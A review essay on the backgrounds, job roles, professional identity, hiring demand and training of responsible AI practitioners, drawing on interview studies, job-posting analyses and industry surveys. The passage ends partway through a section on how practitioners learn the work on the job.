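# Backgrounds, Professional Identity and Competencies of Responsible AI Practitioners

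## Who does responsible AI work and how researchers study them

Responsible AI (RAI) work means finding, assessing and reducing the harms an AI system may cause. A bank does RAI work when it checks whether its credit model rejects women more often than men with the same finances. A software company does it when it tests how its chatbot responds to a user in crisis. Companies also call this work AI ethics, fairness or AI governance. These labels differ in emphasis, but the tasks and the people overlap heavily.

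Engineers, lawyers, designers, philosophers, social scientists and managers all do responsible AI work, and they bring different training and different ideas of what their job requires. Those differences may determine which harms a company finds before its customers do. Researchers have published studies of these practitioners since 2019, and most of the studies rely on practitioners' descriptions of their own work.

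### Mandate, competency and identity

Designated practitioners have RAI work in their official job description, while volunteer practitioners do it on top of, or outside, an official job. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, of whom 15 held official RAI roles and 11 were volunteers. People moved between the two groups. Seven of the 15 had come to their roles from other jobs in the same organisation, and in several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model before its release.

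Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, divide practitioners differently, into "champions" and "non-champions." Champions push for RAI work, either from conviction or because their company appointed them. Non-champions are everyone else who encounters RAI questions in an ordinary job. Because champions include both volunteers and appointed officers, the label doesn't show what mandate a person has. The distinction is useful because it names the larger group, the non-champions, whom most research has left out.

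A competency is a skill, piece of knowledge or behaviour needed to do a job well. A competency framework lists the competencies expected in each role, and employers and teachers use it for hiring, course design or certification. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, searched the two big public frameworks for responsible AI jobs. The American framework, O\*NET, covered 923 occupations and had no entry for an AI ethics manager. The European framework, ESCO, covered 3,008 and listed only related jobs such as data protection officer. Some employers have since written their own role descriptions. The UK Government Digital and Data Profession's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, updated in August 2026, sets out the ethicist's work in government and the skills needed at each level.

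Professional identity is a person's understanding of what kind of professional they are and what that role obliges them to do. The usual academic definition is a little wider. In *Provisional Selves*, a study of junior consultants and investment bankers, Ibarra (1999) describes it as the fairly stable set of attributes, beliefs, values, motives and experiences people use to define themselves in a professional role. Professional identity can differ between colleagues in the same office. Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, argues that developers, testers and architects see themselves differently enough that researchers should stop treating software staff as one group.

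*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 studies, defines three more terms. *Awareness* means recognising that RAI concerns exist, are important and are relevant to the organisation, whether or not one has a duty to act on them. *Knowledge* means the concrete skills and training needed to deal with those concerns. *Attitude* is how much a person or company values RAI principles when they compete with something else, such as model accuracy or an early launch. For example, an engineer can be aware of the company's fairness policy, not know how to test for fairness, and care more about the launch date than about fairness. The review finds that awareness has grown while knowledge lags behind, so a survey in which nearly everyone has heard of RAI is poor evidence of what the respondents can do.

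### From a concern to a changed system

Before a harmful system changes, someone has to notice the problem, see it as their job to fix, know what to do, and get it done. The process can fail at any of these steps, for quite different reasons.

A hypothetical company builds a model to rank job applicants. It trains the model on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and the model learns to give low scores to people with an employment gap of a year or more. Many of these applicants are mothers returning to work.

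An engineer on the team finds the pattern while debugging. It looks to her like a fact about the data, because gaps went with rejection in the past and the model has learned this, as it should. A user researcher meets the same pattern when he interviews an applicant who has sent off forty applications without ever reaching a human being. He thinks the product has treated the applicant badly. The company's lawyer reads a two-page description of the model and suspects indirect sex discrimination. All three have noticed something, but they might not recognise it as the same thing.

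It can be unclear whose job it is to address discrimination in a product. For example, an engineer might think it is a matter for the lawyer, while the lawyer only answers questions from product teams and hasn't been asked about it. A user researcher might feel responsible but report the problem as one of a dozen findings about an application form.

Suppose the engineer takes it on after all. She could try to compare the scores of men and women, but the company does not record applicants' sex, and she has never had to choose among the competing statistical definitions of fairness. The lawyer knows which differences might trouble a court but could not run the comparison. Even if they work it out together, the launch is two weeks away, and the product manager who decides whether to delay it has heard none of this. A course in fairness metrics would help the engineer with her test, but it would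 not change the lawyer's habit of waiting for questions or the launch date.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build, evaluate or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026. They trace a concern through perception (whether it registers as an issue), judgement (how much weight it gets), action (what the person can do in their position) and "materialisation" (whether and in what form it ends up in the system or its rules). The concern may survive whole, or colleagues may narrow it, defer it, hand it to someone else or reject it.

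Do-Ngoc and Carmel treat the moments as recursive rather than a simple sequence, so that acting on one concern changes what a person sees next. They also give technical know-how no stage of its own, because they think choices about data and evidence already involve ethical ones. For example, a developer who decides that certain phrases in an escort advertisement indicate trafficking is making a technical decision about a proxy, but the decision also exposes consenting sex workers to surveillance.

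Anti-trafficking is a useful case because everyone in the field wants to reduce exploitation. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people in the field still disagreed about what responsible action required, depending on their profession, role, earlier experience and institution. For example, investigators tend to prioritize detection and evidence, while people who support survivors tend to prioritize safety. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common each outlook is, but they make it hard to attribute every failure to commercial pressure or indifference.

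### From advocates to job titles

Deng and colleagues start their search in 2018, when, by their account, most technology companies began to engage actively with RAI. In the early studies, RAI work depended on individuals. Many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so because an outsider had complained or because one colleague cared enough to start an informal check.

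Public scandals pushed companies to appoint people to work on ethics. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) point to Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and pre-trial risk scores, and tools that companies developed for the battlefield and immigration enforcement. They call the people who took on this work "ethics owners". In companies, owning a project means being responsible for it across the organisation, usually by coordinating others. All 17 people they interviewed worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base in California, and most had a background in computer science. The term covers both people who owned ethics as part of a formal role and those who took it on voluntarily as a personal mission.

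The job of ethics owners was hard to define because legal, security, content moderation and corporate responsibility teams already had their own responsibilities. Metcalf and colleagues observed that "ethics" came to mean whatever the company was not yet doing but could do. Ethics owners also had to criticise the business in terms it accepted. One told the researchers that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a great deal.

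Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, sort the difficulties into six tensions:

- The ethics owner's own convictions may not match the company's.
- It is easier to win support for limiting a harm than for a change that would benefit users.
- A firm that sells to other firms calls for a different approach from one that sells to the public.
- The results of the work do not show up in the metrics by which the company judges everyone else.
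- The company has data about its users, while the ethics owner has to think about people who never touched the product.
- Harms depend on context, and technology companies are built to scale.

Moss and Metcalf see the ethics owner's job as continuing to work within these tensions, rather than resolving them, while protecting the company's bottom line.

In papers from 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues see a shift towards dedicated posts ranging from RAI engineer to policy analyst, in-house procedures for fairness testing (checking whether a system's results differ systematically between groups of people), and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. They describe this shift as ongoing and incomplete.

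The review's most direct evidence for that trend concerns attitudes more than jobs. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad move towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most of the other comparisons are between different samples from different times. Researchers can recruit people in RAI posts only once companies have created those posts, so the apparent shift may partly reflect who was available to interview. The timing is also unclear because the trend's 2023 date is a year of publication, and studies ordinarily appear about two years after the interviews. For example, Rakova and colleagues published their 2019 interviews in 2021.

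The new posts did not change everyone's habits either. Nahar and colleagues sat in on meetings at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. The organisation had a governance team, templates and training modules, but in the project meetings the governance team attended, RAI topics came up once, in passing.

### How researchers study the work

Deng and colleagues built their corpus between October 2024 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, ran keyword searches in four computer science databases, read the first 300 results per query in broader databases such as Web of Science and PubMed, and then followed citations until they found no new papers. They included peer-reviewed papers published since 2018 that reported empirical work with AI practitioners in industry, and excluded studies that looked only at public-sector developers, academics or crowdworkers.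 All nine authors have published papers that meet these criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, with a mean of 201 respondents and a very wide spread, and 26 used workshops of about a dozen people. Some studies combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. (One detail cannot be right. The review gives the interview samples a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation of 25.79, but with a mean of 27 no set of numbers inside that range can have a standard deviation above about 21.)

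Interviews are good at bringing out how a lawyer and an engineer each describe a problem, which obstacles they run into, what they tried, and why. They are much weaker at showing whether people notice problems, since people can only report the ones they recognised. If an interviewer asked the engineer at the hypothetical hiring company about ethical issues in her work, she might mention none, and the interviewer couldn't tell from her answer whether there were any.

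What people say about their practice can also differ from what they do. At the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, one team filled in its RAI templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it complied. That team could truthfully have reported on a questionnaire that it used the templates. Observation has limits too. The researchers spent about 22 hours at a single organisation and could take notes but not record.

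Interview findings also depend on who agrees to talk. Rakova and colleagues found their 26 participants through contacts and referrals; 21 were in the United States, and only 11 interviews were recorded. They found that about 40% of these participants volunteered their time, which is not an estimate for the industry. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on more interviews, 57 from 2021 and 2023, with people whom the first author found through the public attendee lists of LinkedIn events on AI. According to the paper, they were probably more senior and more engaged than the average practitioner. Samples like these rarely include people who avoid the subject or who left the work in frustration.

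Surveys reach more people but don't remove that problem. Deng and colleagues compare four surveys in which practitioners ranked RAI concerns. Respondents put privacy first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked high in the surveys from 2022 and 2023 and lower in those from 2024 and 2025, but the samples and settings differed too much to tell whether practitioners' views had changed. The agreement on privacy is more persuasive because it held across those differences.

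Researchers need a controlled comparison to find out whether something causes people to notice more. Nahar and colleagues ran one with 29 practitioners, most of them non-champions. Some read ordinary accounts of AI harms, and others read "sticky stories", which were vivid, surprising accounts that a language model had written about the kind of system in question. Those who read the sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms. The study measured behaviour, which is rare in this field, but only during a study session rather than over a working year.

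The evidence is also geographically narrow, although the review gives conflicting figures. In their overview, Deng and colleagues state that about 80% of the studies (130 of 161) had participants from the United States. In their later discussion of awareness, they put the US figure at 38.42% and the UK figure at 14.21%, citing the overview for both. These lower figures probably describe where the researchers work, because 38.42% is 73 out of 190, and 73 is the number of papers with authors at US institutions. Likewise, 14.21% is 27 out of 190, and 27 papers would match the UK's share of authors. So 80% is probably the better guide to the participants. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

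Most of the 161 studies also concern predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications or rank job applicants. Deng and colleagues consider generative AI substantially under-studied as of their August 2025 cut-off. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create problems that earlier interviewees did not face.

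## Backgrounds, job roles and what employers ask for

Job advertisements show what employers request, and CVs show what people in these jobs have, but neither shows what it takes to do the job well. Suppose a company advertises for a responsible AI manager with a computer science degree but hires a woman who studied philosophy, and a year later her colleagues agree that she is good at the job. In this case, a computer science degree was apparently not necessary to do the job well.

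Writers on the RAI workforce often treat these three things as the same, mostly because job postings are public and easy to count while performance is hard to observe. A posting also partly describes what an employer hopes for. Employers may copy it from an older one, ask for more than they expect to get, or never fill the post.

### Seven occupations

After finding no AI ethics manager in the public occupational frameworks, Rismani and Moon built their own framework. Every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired for titles such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI ethics researcher". The searches turned up few relevant jobs, so Rismani and Moon added postings from mailing lists and referrals. They collected 94 postings and kept 79, all from companies or non-profits that wanted someone to put AI ethics into practice. Between June 2021 and February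 2022, they also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. The postings show which qualifications employers asked for, and the interviews give some evidence of which qualifications people in these jobs had.

They sorted most of these jobs into seven occupations:

| Occupation | Postings | Interviews | Main skills employers asked for | Degree employers asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Programming, research, communication; leadership in senior posts | Usually a PhD in computer science or a related field |
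| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Research methods, knowledge of regulation, basic programming and data analysis, work with stakeholders | A PhD in just over half the postings, in fields from law to digital anthropology |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Data analysis in R, Python or SQL, fairness assessment, knowledge of AI regulation | Usually a bachelor's in a quantitative field, with higher degrees preferred |
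| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Software and machine learning development, system safety | Emphasis on experience instead |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Business sense, handling competing priorities, engaging stakeholders | Often none; otherwise a bachelor's or higher, mainly in a technical field |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpreting law and policy, familiarity with AI, management | None |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Building relationships, strategy, technical and policy knowledge | None, except one posting that asked for a policy-related bachelor's |

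A few jobs fitted none of the seven, among them data ethicists, AI ethics consultants and a safety specialist who would look for failures in systems built on language models. (With these included, the counts come to 78 postings and 15 interviews, one off the stated total in each case.)

Employers often wanted people to know a second field as well as their own. They asked data scientists to understand sociology and AI regulation, and they asked policy researchers to program. Interviewees told Rismani and Moon that researchers with the full range of policy and technical knowledge were very hard to find. People who held RAI jobs had usually specialised in one or two disciplines and had worked with people from several others.

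When job postings for technical researchers mentioned experience with AI ethics, they often listed it as preferred rather than required. Employers emphasized values and attitudes, such as concern for the effects of technology on society, more for engineers than for any other occupation, but few asked engineers for good communication skills. An engineer hired on these criteria might care a great deal about a harm but have little practice explaining it to a product manager.

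The clearest mismatch between job postings and the people interviewed was among managers. When employers named degrees for these posts, they mainly named technical ones such as computer science or software engineering. All five managers interviewed had at least a master's degree, but most had studied non-technical fields such as philosophy, media studies or policy, and had taught themselves about responsible AI. Two had technical training. The managers had worked in industry for some time before taking these jobs, but their experience did not cover everything employers asked for in the advertisements.

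The evidence is too thin to conclude that employers ask for the wrong degree. Only seven postings were for managers, and few of them named any degree. Rismani and Moon did not interview the people those employers hired. They found interviewees partly through their own contacts and partly among authors at two academic conferences on AI ethics, which probably favoured people with postgraduate degrees and an interest in the humanities or social sciences.

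Timing may also explain some of the difference. Many interviewees had created their role or were the first to hold it, so they may never have had to meet a list of requirements. A company that later advertises a similar job has to write such a list, and a technical degree is an easy requirement to include. Employers who enforced it would turn away people with the same training as most of these managers.

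All of this describes English-language hiring in North America and Europe before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The interviewees disagreed about the future of the work. Some expected that everyone in a company would eventually handle ethical questions as part of their ordinary jobs, while many thought companies would still need specialists.

### Ethics and governance skills in AI postings

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found signs of both. Wiese and colleagues used US job postings from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from more than 65,000 websites. They identified 4,457,851 AI-related postings from 2018 to 2023 using 72 skill keywords, then searched those postings with 30 keywords for ethics and 58 for governance. They found 388,107 ethics postings and 367,439 governance postings, with 114,913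 postings in both groups.

The results depend heavily on the choice of keywords. Wiese and colleagues started with suggestions from GPT-4, added terms from earlier studies and revised the lists after expert review. The early suggestions for ethics included fairness, privacy and bias, and those for governance included compliance, risk management and oversight. Their contract with Lightcast prevents them from publishing the final lists. If "risk management" stayed on the governance list, a bank that wanted a data scientist with that skill would count as seeking AI governance expertise, even if the risk was that borrowers might default.

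Removing the overlap leaves 640,633 different postings, or about 107,000 a year. This fits the finding by Wiese and colleagues that employers seek more than 100,000 professionals with ethics or governance expertise annually. But most of these people would not have a title such as "AI Ethics Manager", and the study could not fully separate specialists from people who spend a small part of their time on ethics or governance. The figure is therefore better read as the number of AI job advertisements that mention a relevant skill.

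To find out which skills set these jobs apart, Wiese and colleagues calculated a location quotient. Economists normally use this measure to see whether an industry is concentrated in a region. Here it compares how common a skill is in one group of postings with how common it is across the whole job market:

LQ = (k/n) / (P/N)

For AI ethics, n is the number of ethics postings and k is the number of those that ask for the skill. N is the number of all postings, about 39 million in 2023, and P is the number of those that ask for the skill. If 4% of ethics postings and 1% of all postings ask for a skill, the quotient is 4.0, which means the skill is four times as common in ethics postings as in all postings. A quotient of 1 would mean it is equally common in both.

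Wiese and colleagues treat skills with a quotient above 1 as core competencies, but the quotient measures how distinctive a skill is to ethics postings, not how much it matters. A skill in 0.4% of ethics postings and 0.1% of all postings scores 4.0, although hardly any employer in either group asks for it. Communication could be essential to RAI work and still score close to 1, because employers ask for it in all kinds of jobs.

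The choice of comparison group also explains part of the result. Every posting in the ethics group contains an AI keyword, while the 39 million postings include jobs for nurses and lorry drivers, so technical skills will score high regardless of what is special about ethics work. A comparison with other AI jobs would be more informative. The result is probably also partly circular, because one of the high-scoring categories, "Regulation and Legal Compliance", includes skills such as data ethics and knowledge of privacy law, which are close to the terms that Wiese and colleagues used to select the postings.

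The comparison between ethics and governance is more useful, because both groups consist of AI jobs. The distinctive skills in ethics postings covered technology, research, strategy, management, policy and regulation. Scientific and technical skills were less prominent in governance postings, while project management, business analysis, communication, leadership, operations and legal knowledge were more prominent. Only about 30% of the postings in either group also belonged to the other.

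In 2023, ethics skills were most common in postings for computer and information research scientists, appearing in nearly 5% of them, while governance skills were most common in postings for financial specialists. Finance and insurance ranked first among industries for both kinds of skill, followed by the information sector. Finance's high rank makes sense because the industry is heavily regulated, although words like "compliance" and "risk" would appear in many bank job postings anyway.

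#### The rise from 6% to 10%

Wiese and colleagues report that around 6% of AI postings featured "ethics and governance skills" in 2018 and around 10% did five years later. They do not say whether this means postings with both kinds of skill, postings with either kind, or each group separately. Their totals help to narrow it down:

- Postings with both kinds of skill make up 2.6% of the AI postings over the six years, which is too low for a share that rose from 6% to 10%.
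- Postings with either kind make up 14.4%, which is too high unless the share rose far above 10% in the middle years and then fell.
- Ethics postings alone make up 8.7% and governance postings alone 8.2%, and both of these fit.

So the rise most likely applies to each group separately, or to only one of them, and the share of AI postings that mention either group is higher than 10%.

Part of the rise in the share of ethics and governance postings came from employers cutting back on other AI hiring. The total number of AI postings nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, when technology companies were laying people off. Ethics and governance postings fell less, which raised their share.

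### Why Indeed's figure is so much smaller

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a far lower share in postings from 22 countries. Averaged across those countries, the share of AI-related postings that used terms for responsible AI rose from almost zero in 2019 to 0.9% by March 2025. The share was 1% in the United States, 1.2% in the United Kingdom and 1.7% in the Netherlands, the highest of the large markets.

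Most of the gap between this figure and the figure of about 10% comes from the search terms. Hiring Lab looked for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety", whereas Wiese and colleagues also used more general skill terms. An advertisement for a machine learning engineer who understands privacy law could therefore appear in their count but not in Hiring Lab's. But Hiring Lab would count every advertisement from an employer that includes "we are committed to responsible AI" in its standard company description, so neither percentage is a count of RAI jobs. Both sources find that employers mention the subject more often than they used to, and Hiring Lab's data show the growth speeding up from 2024, after the other study's data end.

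The two studies also rank occupations differently, because they calculate percentages from different sets of postings. Wiese and colleagues divided by all the postings in an occupation, and computing occupations came first for ethics in their Lightcast data. Hiring Lab divided only by postings that mention AI. In its US data for April 2024 to March 2025, legal jobs came first at 3.5%, followed by banking and finance and by research and development at 2.3% each. Law firms rarely advertise for AI skills but are relatively likely to mention responsible use when they do, whereas software companies advertise for AI skills constantly and usually don't mention it.

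Hiring Lab expected European employers to mention responsible AI more often because of the EU's AI Act, but it found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI legislation and the share of job postings that mention it. It suggests that reputation may matter as much as law, and that multinational companies often reuse the same advertisement in several countries. The analysis compares countries at a single point in time, so it can't show whether a new law changes hiring within a country.

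### AI duties in privacy and legal departments

Searches for AI jobs can miss people who do RAI work under an older title. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) instead collected US postings for privacy jobs between June and August 2025. They kept 1,143 postings that had a privacy term in the title and privacy duties in the description. More than half mentioned AI. The most common titles were privacy counsel (59 postings) and privacy analyst (48). Only 28 postings were for privacy engineers.

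Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy roles, though some dedicated posts exist. Their finding that AI was mentioned in postings about compliance, law, governance and security supports this conclusion. But the count of more than half includes any posting with a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and some of these terms may refer to the company's products rather than the employee's duties. The researchers checked a sample of 100 postings to find terms they had missed, not to measure how often a match was wrong.

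In spring 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, and published the results with Credo AI in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Asked which department had the main responsibility for AI governance, 22% of respondents named privacy and another 22% named legal and compliance. IT followed at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6% and security at 5%. Very few organisations had a separate department for responsible AI. These figures show where organisations put the work, but they are only indirect evidence of what the people doing it have studied.

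The IAPP also describes how this happened at particular companies. In 2018, the legal and data protection department at Randstad, a recruitment company, was the first there to see the legal implications of machine learning, and it still runs AI governance. IBM gave the task to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Mastercard's programme grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams, and its core team now includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. In cases like Randstad's, the department that first raised the issue became responsible for it, whether or not anyone had compared its skills with other departments'.

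Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no additional staff in the following year, and 78% said they would need between one and ten. Yet just 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. The IAPP describes the people needed both as additional staff and as people to "task" with AI governance, so many of them may be existing employees who would take on another duty. Some respondents complained of a shortage of qualified AI professionals (31% in the detailed results, 23.5% in the summary). But 49% complained that their organisation did not understand its compliance obligations, and hiring another specialist might not solve that.

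The IAPP sells training and certification in AI governance, and Credo AI sells governance software, so both gain if these findings persuade companies that they need more trained people and better tools. The report also quotes the head of responsible AI at HCLTech, a technology company, recommending the IAPP's certificate to job seekers in the field. The survey's predictions of demand therefore deserve more caution than its description of current arrangements, but the survey shouldn't be dismissed, since it includes unflattering results such as the low rate of recruitment.

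The prominence of privacy departments may also reflect whom the IAPP can reach. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) is based on a separate pay survey of more than 1,600 people in the IAPP's "global community", conducted in March and April 2025. At least 77% of them held an IAPP certificate, which can't be typical of RAI practitioners. If the governance survey drew on similar people, it would have missed many companies where engineers or product teams do the work and nobody belongs to a privacy association.

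In the pay survey, median pay was higher for people who worked in both privacy and AI governance ($169,700) than for those who worked only in AI governance ($151,800) or only in privacy (about $123,000). People in technical AI governance roles in the technology sector had a median of $221,000. These medians are not adjusted for other factors, so people who do both jobs may earn more because they are more senior or live in countries with higher pay.

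The departments that take on this work may be getting smaller. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found a median privacy team of five, down from eight a year earlier. The figure covers only privacy staff, and the two years' respondents may work at different kinds of organisation. If the fall is real, a privacy lawyer who gains responsibility for AI may also be covering for colleagues who have left.

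### How people arrive in these jobs

techUK, a trade association with about 1,000 member companies, gives a broader account of practitioners' careers in the United Kingdom. In techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), the backgrounds include philosophy, compliance, computer science, law, social science and business management. Many practitioners started in a conventional job and moved across as the field developed. Early practitioners often noticed an ethical gap in how their company built AI, began to work on it and gradually turned that into a position. People with technical training often recalled a moment when an ethical problem changed their direction, while those from the humanities and social sciences described long periods of private study.

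This account describes the backgrounds of people who hold these jobs, and it is consistent with Rismani and Moon's interviews, whose participants had also often created their own roles. But techUK based it on published literature and discussions with practitioners, and does not say how many people it spoke to, so it can't show what proportion are philosophers or lawyers. It is also not entirely independent of Rismani and Moon's study, which it cites.

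People who chose responsible AI work may differ considerably from those who were assigned it. Someone who spots a problem and builds a job around it has shown that they notice such problems and consider them their responsibility. A data protection officer who is given AI governance as an extra duty may have done neither, but may know far more about running an assessment. techUK notes that data protection staff are increasingly taking on AI governance, and cites an IAPP figure of 69%. Yener and colleagues give the same percentage for chief privacy officers alone, a much smaller and more senior group, so it is doubtful whether the figure applies to data protection staff in general.

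techUK compares the field to privacy work about twenty years ago, before that had standard career paths. It reports that more people now enter through specialised degrees in AI ethics and governance, and it expects routes to become more regular. Company size matters as well. Large companies can afford specialists, while smaller ones tend to add RAI duties to an existing governance or technical role.

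techUK considers the variety of backgrounds a strength, but it also worries that ethics work could shrink into filling in compliance checklists. The evidence on hiring gives some support to this concern. If AI governance usually sits with privacy and legal staff, companies will tend to be good at spotting problems that break a rule. They may be slower to see a product that treats people badly but legally, such as the hiring system that leaves an applicant without any human contact after forty applications. This is an inference from where the jobs are, though. Neither the IAPP nor Yener and colleagues compared the problems that different departments found.

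### What good performance requires

Rismani and Moon describe five steps for building a competency framework, taken from a handbook by Seema Sanghi. The developer defines the purpose of the job, identifies the competencies that predict superior performance, validates them, applies the framework and keeps it up to date. Rismani and Moon worked on the first two steps and call their framework preliminary. For the second step, they relied on what employers requested and what practitioners thought important. They did not measure anyone's performance, so they could not tell whether people with the listed skills do better work.

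techUK has the same difficulty when it sets out the competencies that it considers essential for effective practice. It lists analytical skill, research ability, process management and the ability to build consensus, and it thinks technical literacy is useful even when deep expertise is not required. The list is plausible, and it overlaps a good deal with what Rismani and Moon's interviewees said. But experienced practitioners may simply value the skills that they happen to have. A philosopher who has succeeded in the job can sincerely report that ethical reasoning was the key to it, and an engineer in the next office can say the same of programming.

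The IAPP concludes that privacy departments and ethics and compliance departments are probably the better choices to lead AI governance. It bases this on respondents' confidence that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 67% where the privacy department led, 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT led. However, confidence is a poor measure of performance, because an IT manager who knows how many undocumented models the company runs might be less confident than a privacy officer who has never seen a list of them, and might be right. Organisations with IT in charge were also less likely to use AI at all, so their respondents may have had less reason to prepare for the law.

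Even a proper measure of results would need to separate the effect of a person's background from the effect of their position. According to the IAPP, the most senior AI governance employee reported to the general counsel in 56% of organisations where legal and compliance led the work, and in only 2% of those where IT led it. If lawyers turned out to be better at stopping harmful launches, the reason might be their training or their boss's authority to stop a launch.

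Job advertisements may leave out some of what the work demands. Wiese and colleagues point out that an AI ethicist may have to recommend something that costs the employer money, and they doubt that employers will advertise for a quality such as bravery. The policy analyst whom Rismani and Moon interviewed said the job took bravery because it meant repeatedly questioning the status quo over a long time. Employers in their sample came close to asking for bravery when they advertised for directors who would challenge the status quo and were also clearly committed to the company's values. The postings did not explain what a director should do when the two conflict.

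A direct test would be to give people from different backgrounds the same system, compare the harms they identify, and then follow what happens to those concerns at work. The "sticky stories" experiment by Nahar and colleagues shows that the first part, comparing harms, is practical. A researcher could use much the same method to compare engineers, lawyers and philosophers, provided there were enough of each and they had similar experience with that kind of system.

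## How practitioners learn the work

People who do RAI work usually learned much of it after university. Computer science departments have taught ethics in some form for decades, and US departments must cover it to be accredited. But a student could take several courses on building AI systems without discussing the harms those systems cause, and this was probably normal for people who graduated before 2020.

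### Ethics in university courses

Saltz and colleagues (2019) checked 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at the 20 top-ranked US computer science programmes. They found an ethics-related topic, such as privacy or fairness, in the syllabus or description of 36, some of which were devoted to ethics. Only 12% of the technical courses mentioned ethics, even though the researchers counted borderline cases generously. Later papers sometimes credit the 12% to Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), who cite it in *More Than "If Time Allows"* but studied what courses teach when they include ethics.

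Garrett, Beard and Fiesler analysed 31 courses on AI ethics and 20 technical AI courses with some ethics content. Bias appeared in 87% of the ethics courses, law and policy in 55%, and privacy in 32%. Only two of the 31 listed traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism. The technical courses mostly covered bias, fairness and privacy, possibly treating them as mathematical concepts. Most technical courses left ethics until the last two classes, and one planned to discuss it only "if time allows".

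A syllabus may not show all the ethics students are taught, because lecturers may discuss it without listing it and some departments teach it in a separate compulsory course. The samples also favoured well-known universities and lecturers who share their materials online.

In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue that adding ethics to computing degrees will not be enough while each discipline teaches it alone. They surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and read the full syllabus for 84. They found only five courses that students from different majors could take together, and none that discussed the limits of its own discipline. Computing and humanities courses also assigned different books, and hardly any had authors from both fields.

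Raji and colleagues see a ranking of disciplines behind this separation. Academics call computing "hard" and "applied" and the humanities "soft", which suggests that engineers' knowledge is more certain and more useful. A computing student who takes a short ethics course may then feel ready to handle social questions alone. Raji and colleagues call this imagined all-rounder an "ethical unicorn". They also doubt that better-educated engineers could prevent most harms, because executives or sales staff often make the harmful decisions without engineers present.

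The syllabi support the claim that the disciplines are separate better than the claim that computing ranks first. Raji and colleagues counted about 52% of the courses in humanities, social science or professional departments and 44% in computing, engineering or mathematics. Contempt was mutual, since some humanities courses taught that quantitative methods cannot address certain harms. The ranking claim relies more on computing's history and economic power. The figure of five open courses may be too low, because the researchers could not read most of the syllabi.

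Newer studies report similar problems. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) analyzes 24 syllabi from 16 institutions, partly with a language model. Most courses taught fairness as a set of definitions, measurements and corrections, and only four institutions had courses that named justice as a topic. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) also finds too little attention to power and historical injustice, and finds that universities' support for AI ethics teaching is inconsistent and often depends on politics.

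Recent evidence on how many AI courses include ethics is more limited. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on computer science students' job searches, a growing number of technical courses have ethics modules. The 2025 syllabus study cannot measure that growth because it covered only courses on fairness, ethics or closely related subjects. The 12% figure is therefore out of date, but it still describes the education of many people now in mid-career.

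### Learning on the job

For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 people at 16 organisations. Sixteen were practitioners with some RAI experience, including software engineers, product managers and designers. The other 24 were "RAI educators", who developed courses or other learning materials for practitioners, often alongside another job. The interviews probably took place in 2023, since one participant recalled the arrival of Lensa, an app whose AI portraits were popular in late 2022. The researchers found that people learned from earlier experience, by searching for material, and from other people.

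Some participants drew on what they had learned before they worked on AI, for example by studying design, social psychology or medical ethics, or by dealing with data privacy in a city government. They found it difficult to apply this knowledge to their current jobs. Few had learned about ethics in a computer science course, either because they had studied something else or because their courses had left it out.

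Most participants searched for learning material themselves, though some employers also required training. They looked through company websites, online courses, research papers, social media and books on algorithmic bias. Many worried that they could not tell which sources were reliable, and one product manager relied heavily on academics with large followings on Twitter. An educator pointed out that her company had used "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" for overlapping work, so a newcomer might not know which term to search for.

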